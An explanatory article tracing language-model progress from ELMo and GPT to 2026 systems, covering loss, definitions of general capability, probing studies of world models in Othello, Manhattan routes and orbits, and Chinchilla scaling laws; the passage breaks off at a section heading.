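# How progress in language models bears on general AI capability and on forecasts of its effects

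## What do progress in language processing and general capability mean?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, which held some 30,000 to 40,000 entries in the models of 2017 and 2018. Language models have since become the base of most general-purpose AI. They answer questions, write software and, with additions, describe pictures and direct robots. Many people therefore treat progress in language modelling as evidence about AI more broadly, including how soon machines might match human beings at most work. Whether they should depends on how much improvement in one ability carries over to others, and on what they mean by "general".

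### From one system per task to one model

Natural language processing, the older name for the field, covers tasks such as translation, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether a review is favourable. Until 2018, researchers built a separate system for each task. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) lists the previous best single systems on six standard tests, which ranged from question answering to picking out names in news reports. Each system came from a different paper. To tackle another task, a group had to collect thousands of examples that people had labelled with the right answer, then train a new network on them.

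Most of these systems began with word vectors, lists of numbers that researchers had computed from large amounts of unlabelled text so that words used in similar ways had similar numbers. But each word had the same vector in every sentence, and everything above that first layer was trained from scratch. For ELMo, Peters and colleagues trained a pair of language models, one running forwards and one backwards, on about 30 million sentences, froze them, and fed their internal states into existing task systems as extra input. This beat all six records, though each task still had its own system. On the question-answering test, it raised their baseline's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale up to 100, from 81.1 to 85.8.

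Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, used the same network design for every task. They first trained a language model to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. This stage, called pretraining, needs no labels because the text already contains the right answers. They then trained the same network further on each task, which is called fine-tuning. The method, ULMFiT, cut errors by 18 to 24% on most of six text-classification datasets. With 100 labelled film reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews.

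The other ingredient was the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. It turns each token into a vector, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the result through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value from every vector, compares each position's query with the keys, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts its final vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. When the task is to predict the next token, each position can use only itself and earlier positions, because later ones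 contain the answer. A transformer processes all the positions of a training passage at once, instead of one at a time like earlier recurrent networks, so it trains much faster on parallel hardware.

OpenAI combined pretraining with the transformer in 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer transformer, GPT, on more than 7,000 unpublished books and fine-tuned it for twelve tasks, adding little more than an output layer each time. GPT beat the previous best results on nine of the tasks. But on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 56.0%, while an older recurrent network trained on several tasks together scored 61.7%.

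In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) trained a network differently, by hiding 15% of the tokens and having it predict them from the words on both sides. BERT is therefore not a next-token predictor in the strict sense. It set records on eleven tasks. Fine-tuning took an hour or less per task on a single cloud processor, but it produced a separate copy of the model each time, so one general method and a shared pretrained model yielded eleven specialized models.

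GPT-2 did not need a separate copy for each task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) starts from the difficulty of building enough datasets to cover all tasks one at a time. OpenAI trained the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on millions of web pages and then gave it a document followed by questions. According to the paper's abstract, it reached 55 F1 on CoQA, a question-answering test, equalling or beating three of four baseline systems without using any of the test's 127,000-odd training examples. When Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they pointed out that GPT-2's score was by then more than 35 points behind that of the best fine-tuned system.

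GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Brown and colleagues did no fine-tuning. They described each task in the prompt, the text that the user supplies, with no worked examples (zero-shot), one (one-shot), or as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). A translation prompt, for instance, contains an instruction, a few English words with their French equivalents, and a new English word. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score equalled or beat those of fine-tuned systems that also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 did badly on some reading-comprehension sets and on ANLI, another test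 of whether one sentence follows from another. Still, a single unchanged model had attempted more than two dozen tests, and larger models tended to benefit more from examples in the prompt.

### What loss measures

Progress in language processing can mean higher marks on tasks like these. It can also mean better prediction of text as such, and for that researchers use the loss. A language model builds up the probability of a passage in steps: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities over the N tokens of the passage, and lower is better:

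loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

If each word in the sentence "Rain fell all night" is one token, a model might give "Rain" a probability of 0.1, then "fell" 0.2, "all" 0.5 and "night" 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 1.61, 0.69 and 0.22, and their average, 1.21, is the model's loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 3.3, equivalent to choosing at each step among 3.3 equally likely tokens. Radford and colleagues reported a perplexity of 18.4 for GPT on its corpus of books, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.91. Losses and perplexities are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into the same tokens.

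If a second model doubles the probability of "fell" to 0.4, the loss drops to 1.03. A third model that left "fell" unchanged and doubled the probability of "all" to 1.0 would show the same drop. So the loss measures how much prediction improved, but not which piece of knowledge or skill produced the improvement. Developers can forecast loss rather well from model size, data and computation, using fitted formulas known as scaling laws, but they can't tell from that forecast alone what the model will be able to do.

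### Breadth, correlation and efficiency

"General capability" is harder to define. Its plainest meaning is that a system can do many different things. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define generality as expected performance over an environment of tasks. This is the average of a model's scores on the tasks, each from 0 to 1, weighted by each task's probability in the environment. A model that scores 0.9 on translation, 0.6 on summarising and 0.3 on arithmetic has a generality of 0.6 if the tasks count equally, and 0.525 if arithmetic counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. Dhar and colleagues concede that an average can hide whether a model fails only on trivial tasks or only on the hardest, so they add a measure of how success is spread along a scale of difficulty. They hold that, beyond these measures, evaluation does not need the idea of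 intelligence. This approach has the merit of relying on what one can observe, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and weights, and that choice affects the score.

Human intelligence testing suggests another way to understand general capability. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of test also tended to do well on seemingly unrelated ones. He proposed a single general factor, g, to explain the correlations. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares g to physical fitness. If a large group of people sprinted, ran marathons, swam and threw basketballs, their results would correlate, and a statistician could extract a general factor of physical ability. That factor would not imply that the human body can cope with every environment; it could not survive on Venus, for example. A general factor also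 describes differences among many test-takers, so one model's scores alone cannot reveal one.

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, took a third view and defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. This is how much new skill a system gains, over a stated range of tasks, relative to its priors (what its makers built in) and its experience (the data it has had), allowing for how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. He chose this definition because an engineer with unlimited priors or unlimited data can get a system to any level of skill. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer this about a machine whose makers programmed it to play.

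Chollet's example of skill gained in this way is a lookup table that stores a good move for each of an enormous number of situations in a video game. In any new situation, the program plays the move stored for the most similar recorded one, and it plays well if the recorded situations are dense enough. The example extends to many games, since a program that combined such tables for a hundred games would have a high average score across them. That program would be general in the first sense but not at all in Chollet's, because it could not play another game until somebody recorded that game as densely as the rest, whereas a person who had played the first hundred might pick it up in an evening.

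He thought real systems were closer to this than their publicity suggested. OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, in a version limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the system's public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical concern about ARC-AGI, the family of puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency. A test built around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. Dhar and colleagues add that models which score higher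 on ARC-AGI do not always score higher on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. That is fair evidence that the two tests measure different things, but it doesn't settle which of them, if either, measures intelligence. These concerns count more against ARC-AGI than against Chollet's definition.

In-context learning makes the definition awkward to apply. In 2019 Chollet classed the deep-learning systems of the day with lookup tables. A year later GPT-3 could use an invented word correctly after being given a single definition. That is very efficient learning if experience is counted from the start of the prompt. But if it is counted from the start of pretraining, the experience is 300 billion tokens, and it is hard to establish how much of any supposedly new task was among them. Brown and colleagues chose the term "in-context learning" to cover both the case where the model learns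 a task from the prompt and the case where it recognises one from its training data.

### What people call transfer

Transfer in the proper sense takes place inside one trained model, when training on one task improves performance on another. If a new model writes better prose than its predecessor and is also better at mathematics, that alone doesn't show that skill in language has transferred. Showing this requires a comparison in which only the training on the first task changes. Howard and Ruder made such a comparison between their pretrained network and training from scratch. Radford and colleagues varied how many of GPT's pretrained layers they carried over into fine-tuning. They found that each layer helped, with a gain of up to 9% on one test of inference between sentences when they carried over all of them.

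A method can also move to a new field without anything a model has learned moving with it. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for translation, then trained a new one from scratch to analyse the grammar of English sentences, reusing the design but none of the first network's parameters. ULMFiT borrowed its method in the same way from image recognition, where specialists had long fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When a newly trained transformer succeeds in a distant field, that is evidence that the design is versatile, but not that learning from text helps in that field.

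Scores may also rise together because developers work on everything at once. A new release may have more data, more computation, and extra practice in whatever skills customers want and benchmarks test, so prose and mathematics can both improve without either helping the other. Chollet similarly objected that when a test combines many tasks, developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for each one. Forecasters can use a correlation that comes from shared effort as long as the effort stays shared, but it can break down once laboratories concentrate on one skill or reach a skill for which they have no training data.

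### What a language model contains in 2026

Language models from 2018 to 2020 did little more than predict text. By 2026, the term covers much more. Pretraining is still the first and longest stage, but the data usually include images as well as text. In post-training, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate worked examples, which turns it from a program that continues a passage into an assistant that answers. In reinforcement learning, also part of post-training, the model attempts problems itself, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

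Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. People first got models to do this through prompts. *Dive into Deep Learning* says that adding "Let's think step by step" was enough to elicit some reasoning from large models without any examples. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way. The blogger naren219 recounts in *models of intelligence* that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1-Zero from a pretrained model, V3, using reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero used more steps on harder problems, but it also produced text that was hard to read and mixed several languages.

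Finally, what a system can do depends on its harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. When a 2026 system repairs a program after running its own code twenty times, its success may come from pretraining on text, reinforcement learning on programming problems, the tool that ran the code, or the chance to try again after nineteen failures. Someone who says text prediction alone couldn't do this may therefore not disagree with someone who points to a "language model" doing it.

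## Why might predicting text teach more than language?

What a language model can do depends partly on what it can learn from predicting text. People's subjects and reasons for writing shape the text they produce. A proof sets out a chain of reasoning, a bug report describes how a program behaved, and a reply in a conversation reflects what the speaker knows and wants. A model could therefore predict such texts better if it represented, in some form, whatever shaped them.

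Suppose a web page contains "17 × 24 =". A model that has learned only to expect a three-digit number might spread its probability evenly over all 900 of them. If the number is a single token, the loss on that token is ln 900, about 6.8. A model that can multiply gives 408 a probability close to 1, so its loss is close to zero. A model can also lower its loss by working out what a program will print, how a proof ends, or what a character in a story would say before she has heard the news.

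Learning to multiply lowers the average loss by only about 0.00007, though, if such sums account for one token in 100,000. Learning spelling, grammar and common phrases helps with far more tokens. A model can also get some of the benefit without learning to multiply, by memorising common products or learning that a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 4 gives a number ending in 8. So representing what lies behind a text would help a model predict it, but training won't necessarily produce that representation.

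### Many tasks at once

OpenAI's researchers put the argument in terms of tasks when they introduced GPT-2. A system for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of an answer given a question. A system for many tasks needs p(output | input, task). A single sequence of text can contain the task, the input and the output, as GPT-3's translation prompts later did, and predicting the output in such a prompt means translating. A model that predicted all text perfectly would therefore do every task that appears in text as well as the people who wrote it, and would reproduce their mistakes. naren219 repeats the slogan that next-token prediction is "massively multi-task learning".

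GPT-2 was far from predicting text perfectly. Prediction still taught it some translation from very few examples, though not enough to be useful. Its developers had filtered out most non-English pages, which left only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 scored 11.5 on French-to-English translation, on a scale up to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5.

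### Prediction as compression

Prediction is also mathematically equivalent to compression, so researchers can test a text model on data that isn't text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used arithmetic coding, a standard technique that turns any predictor into a lossless compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a slice as wide as its predicted probability. It keeps the slice for the token that occurs, divides that slice the same way for the second token, and continues to the end.

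With the probabilities used earlier for "Rain fell all night", the final slice has a width of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008. Any number inside the slice identifies the sentence to anyone with the same model, so the coder sends a short binary fraction from it. This takes about −log₂ 0.008, or 7 bits, plus a small overhead, while storing the 19 characters at 8 bits each takes 152 bits. Apart from the overhead, the length of the message in bits is the model's total loss, so training a model to lower its loss is the same as training it to compress.

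The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried this with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, which was trained on web text, code and books. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces. Chinchilla compressed the Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size. For images and speech, the paper's main table reports 48.0% and 21.0%, while its abstract reports 43.4% and 16.4%. By either set of figures, Chinchilla did better than the specialised formats PNG, which compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, which compressed the speech to 30.3%.

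Chinchilla did this by in-context learning. Its compression improved as it got further into each piece, so it was picking up that piece's regularities as it went. Small transformers that the team trained on Wikipedia alone, with 200,000 to 3.2 million parameters, compressed new Wikipedia text well but made the image data about twice as large. They differed from Chinchilla in both size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

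These percentages leave out the model itself, which the recipient also needs. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so including it brings the "compressed" gigabyte to about 14,000% of its original size. The formal link between compressing and generalising depends on counting the model as part of the message, because otherwise a large enough model could simply store the data. Storage is an unlikely explanation here, since Chinchilla had trained on text, but that link alone doesn't prove that a large model with a low loss has understood anything.

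The audio result was also narrow. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) reports that FLAC compressed nearly every kind of recording better than the same method did. On one set of bird recordings at 8-bit resolution, FLAC shrank the files about sixfold and the language model about fourfold. The language model did better on only two sets, both at 8 bits, one of them a collection of spoken digits. Learning from text seems to have given Chinchilla a real but limited skill at finding patterns in unfamiliar sequences, which is quite different from knowing what a picture shows.

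### The octopus, and the brain

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no amount of text prediction can teach meaning. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In their view, a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn that relation.

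In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the octopus has heard plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus can't build anything or connect the words "rope" and "coconut" with objects, though "Cool idea, great job!" may satisfy A. Finally, A reports being attacked by a bear, with only some sticks to hand, and asks what to do. The octopus has no stock reply that will help, and A finds out that B isn't there.

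The octopus story claims that the octopus doesn't learn what words mean, and predicts that this would show in an emergency. But the octopus had only overheard two people chatting, while a web-scale corpus includes advice about bears, accounts of people who met them, and a good deal about levers and sticks. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a message like A's, its continuations were useless, but later models give sensible advice. Bender and Koller can reply that such advice comes from people who did know about bears, and that a model which rearranges it still doesn't know what a bear is. This reply defends the claim about meaning but gives up the prediction about behaviour, which is what forecasters of capability mostly care about.

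Corpora also contain more than form. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained on Java code alone, with no inputs or outputs, could not learn to run programs. But they granted that tests stating what a program should return would supply some of the missing information, and real code contains many such tests. Their argument also concerns systems that learn from text alone, which by 2026 excludes most leading models.

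A different objection comes from neuroscience. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) distinguished formal competence (command of words and grammar) from functional competence (using language to reason, draw on facts and follow a situation). In the human brain, a network of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes handles formal competence, and it responds little when people do sums or solve logic problems. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) added evidence that some people who have lost nearly all language after brain damage can still do arithmetic and play chess, while some people with intellectual disabilities speak fluently. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that the models of the time had nearly human formal competence but patchy functional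 competence, and that listeners wrongly take fluency as a sign of thought.

That is a good reason to distrust fluency, but a weaker reason to think that text can teach only language, because people use both systems when they write. The answer to a sum depends on arithmetic, whichever part of the brain does it, so a model that reliably predicts the answer needs some way of getting it. Mahowald and colleagues allowed for this. They thought a model would need separate machinery for separate functions, which could be built in by its makers or might emerge in training. Researchers can look for such machinery.

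### A board inside a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for it in a small GPT trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, so a disc's colour has to be worked out from who placed it and how many times it has changed since. The network, Othello-GPT, had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves, without being given the rules or shown a board.

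After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%, which rules out memorised games as the explanation.

The researchers used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations, the numbers passing between its layers. A non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, got the state of a square (black, white or empty) wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for an untrained copy of the network. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time.

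A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that the probe can extract. It does not show how much of the computation the probe did itself. The list of moves also contains the board position in this sense, since a clever enough program can work it out from the moves, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this doubt about the non-linear probe. Nor does a successful probe show that the network uses the information, which may be a by-product in the activations with no influence on the output.

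To address the second problem, Li and colleagues paused the network partway through its computation, changed its activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour, and let the computation continue, repeating the change at later layers. If the network used its internal representation of the board, it should now predict moves that were legal on the altered board. It did, even for boards that no legal game could reach.

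Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely dealt with the first problem in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Because the network predicts moves for black and white in turn, they used a linear probe to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of colours. Its accuracy was 99.6%, compared with about 75% for a linear probe for colours. They could also edit the network's representation of the board simply by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. In 1,000 test positions, they counted the legal moves that the network missed and the illegal ones that it predicted, judged against the altered board. These errors averaged 2.72 per position without editing and 0.10 with it.

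Later work has mostly confirmed this and made it more precise. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a floor, which is the accuracy possible from knowing where the discs are but ignoring every colour change. The linear probe for colours falls below that floor, so its 75% accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks the board. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the editing experiment in networks trained on several versions of the rules, and finds that directions learned from one version work nearly as well for editing boards in another.

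But the network's internal board explains only part of what it does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the internal board still changed the network's predictions at that stage, which suggests that it runs more than one method in parallel.

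*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all of them predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then fitted maps between the internal states of different models, without giving the fitting procedure any matched pairs of states, and reported accuracies of up to 99%. They regard this as a counter-example to Bender and Koller, because models trained only on move sequences had recovered the layout of a board. It is a fair answer to the claim that form carries no information about the world behind it. But the moves completely determine an Othello board, while sentences about bears fall far short of determining what bears are like.

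In the same experiments, models that had already learned English often did worse at Othello than copies starting from random parameters. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 74.4% of the time if it had first been trained on English and 49.2% if it hadn't. Mistral showed the opposite pattern, with 33.8% illegal moves after English training and 48.2% without it. Next-token prediction on Othello games taught these networks about the board, but learning English first did not reliably help.

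### Inside models of ordinary text

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of tens of thousands of places to Meta's Llama 2 models, which are trained on ordinary text, and fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. For the largest model, the probe explained about 90% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world that it hadn't been fitted on, though it did much worse within New York City. Similar probes recovered when historical figures died and when films and songs came out. When the researchers left a whole country out of the fitting, the probe tended to put that country's places in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. So the model may hold a good deal of geography that the probe assembles into a map, and accurate coordinates alone don't show that the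 model uses a map to answer questions.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) edited the internal representations of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model produced "Sacramento". So the model used an intermediate fact that did not appear in the prompt. The researchers reported that their methods gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

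### Routes through Manhattan

Editing a network's representation can show that the network uses it for the task it was trained on, but not that the representation is complete enough for other tasks. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why good prediction is a poor guide to completeness. The paper proves that a model has recovered the rules of a system if it always predicts exactly which tokens can come next, but a model that is nearly always right may have recovered none of them. For example, in a version of Connect-4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

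One study tested transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Its map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from 91 million random walks. The models did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the first model's routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. A linear probe recovered the current intersection from the model's internal activations more than 90% of the time.

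Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of journeys that had reached the same intersection and shared a destination. Since the streets ahead are identical, a model with a map should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. To draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, the researchers needed streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

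Detours exposed the practical cost. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to the destination, and counted how many journeys remained valid:

| Share of turns replaced at random | Model trained on shortest routes | Model trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |

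The right-hand column is as important as the result people often cite as proof that transformers don't learn maps. Random walks cover every combination of streets, most of which efficient routes leave out. The pattern was the same in Othello, where a network trained on random games kept making legal moves after detours, while one trained on about 140,000 human championship games failed at once. How well a network models a world seems to depend heavily on whether its training data include unusual routes or moves, and human text resembles the championship games more than the random ones in this respect.

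Vafa and colleagues also gave general-purpose models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 on the measure of consistency. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. All eight predate the reasoning models that began appearing in late 2024.

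### Kepler without Newton

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of distance, and the same law applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions.

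Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at only 1% of the points in our own solar system. A network that had learned Newton's law should need few examples, but this one predicted poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its predictions. The program found a different, nonsensical law in each of five samples. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and not on distance. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law in all five.

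They also tested three leading reasoning models of mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 points and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems and the models weren't told that the numbers were forces. All three can state Newton's law, so they failed to recognise that it applied. That is a real weakness, but a different one from having no law to apply. The result is also weak evidence about the models of 2026.

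In their 2025 work, Vafa and colleagues also found a middle case in Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept what it needed for its training task, predicting moves. That training still helped with a different task, identifying which colour had more discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

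Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit result to the set-up. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so it began training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together in space. Even after training, its tokens encoded position only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead trained a network on coordinates given as plain numbers, adding noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. In a simplified version of the problem, this network predicted orbits better than the token-based one.

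The transformer's internal representation depended on how many earlier positions it received. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the network had little besides the force to base its predictions on, and the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. So a transformer can represent Newton's force, but the network given 100 positions made more accurate predictions. Training in this setting therefore did not favor Newton's force over Kepler's ellipse, and the researchers got the Newtonian representation only by limiting the input. The evidence for it again comes from a probe, so it is still unknown whether the network would use the force on a new task.

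## Does better text prediction bring better performance on tasks?

Most evidence about large language models comes from measuring their outputs, because few models are as easy to inspect as Othello-GPT. Researchers record how loss falls as they train models with more parameters and data, then check whether test scores rise too. Test scores have been much harder to predict than loss.

### A formula for loss

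At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They then fitted a formula that gives a model's final loss, L, from its number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every word another person will write. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the last two terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls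 to 1.81.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The larger model therefore takes 100 times as much computation to train, and perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1. We can't tell from these figures whether the larger model can do long division.

A small fall in loss can still come with a large rise in scores. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its training took about as much computation as Chinchilla's, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. Chinchilla also predicted text better in every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of writing and code. Yet it scored lower than Gopher in four MMLU subjects,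 including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic (33% against 36%).

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended that developers with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter.

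In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI checked the formula using 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponent b to 0.28 made the formula even less accurate. The new constants bring the ratio back to about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), a separate check, also supports the original advice.

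| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss at ten times each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Re-estimate, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The two versions give nearly the same loss for a model of Chinchilla's size, but the re-estimate makes the gain from the tenfold increase more than a quarter smaller. It also puts Chinchilla closer to the lowest achievable loss, about 0.16 above it instead of 0.25. Forecasters who extrapolate loss therefore depend on constants that a single research team can get wrong.

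Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusions from small models if they tune them poorly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when, for each model size, they tried only four combinations of training settings such as the learning rate, but they got an accurate one when they tried 256.

### From loss to test scores

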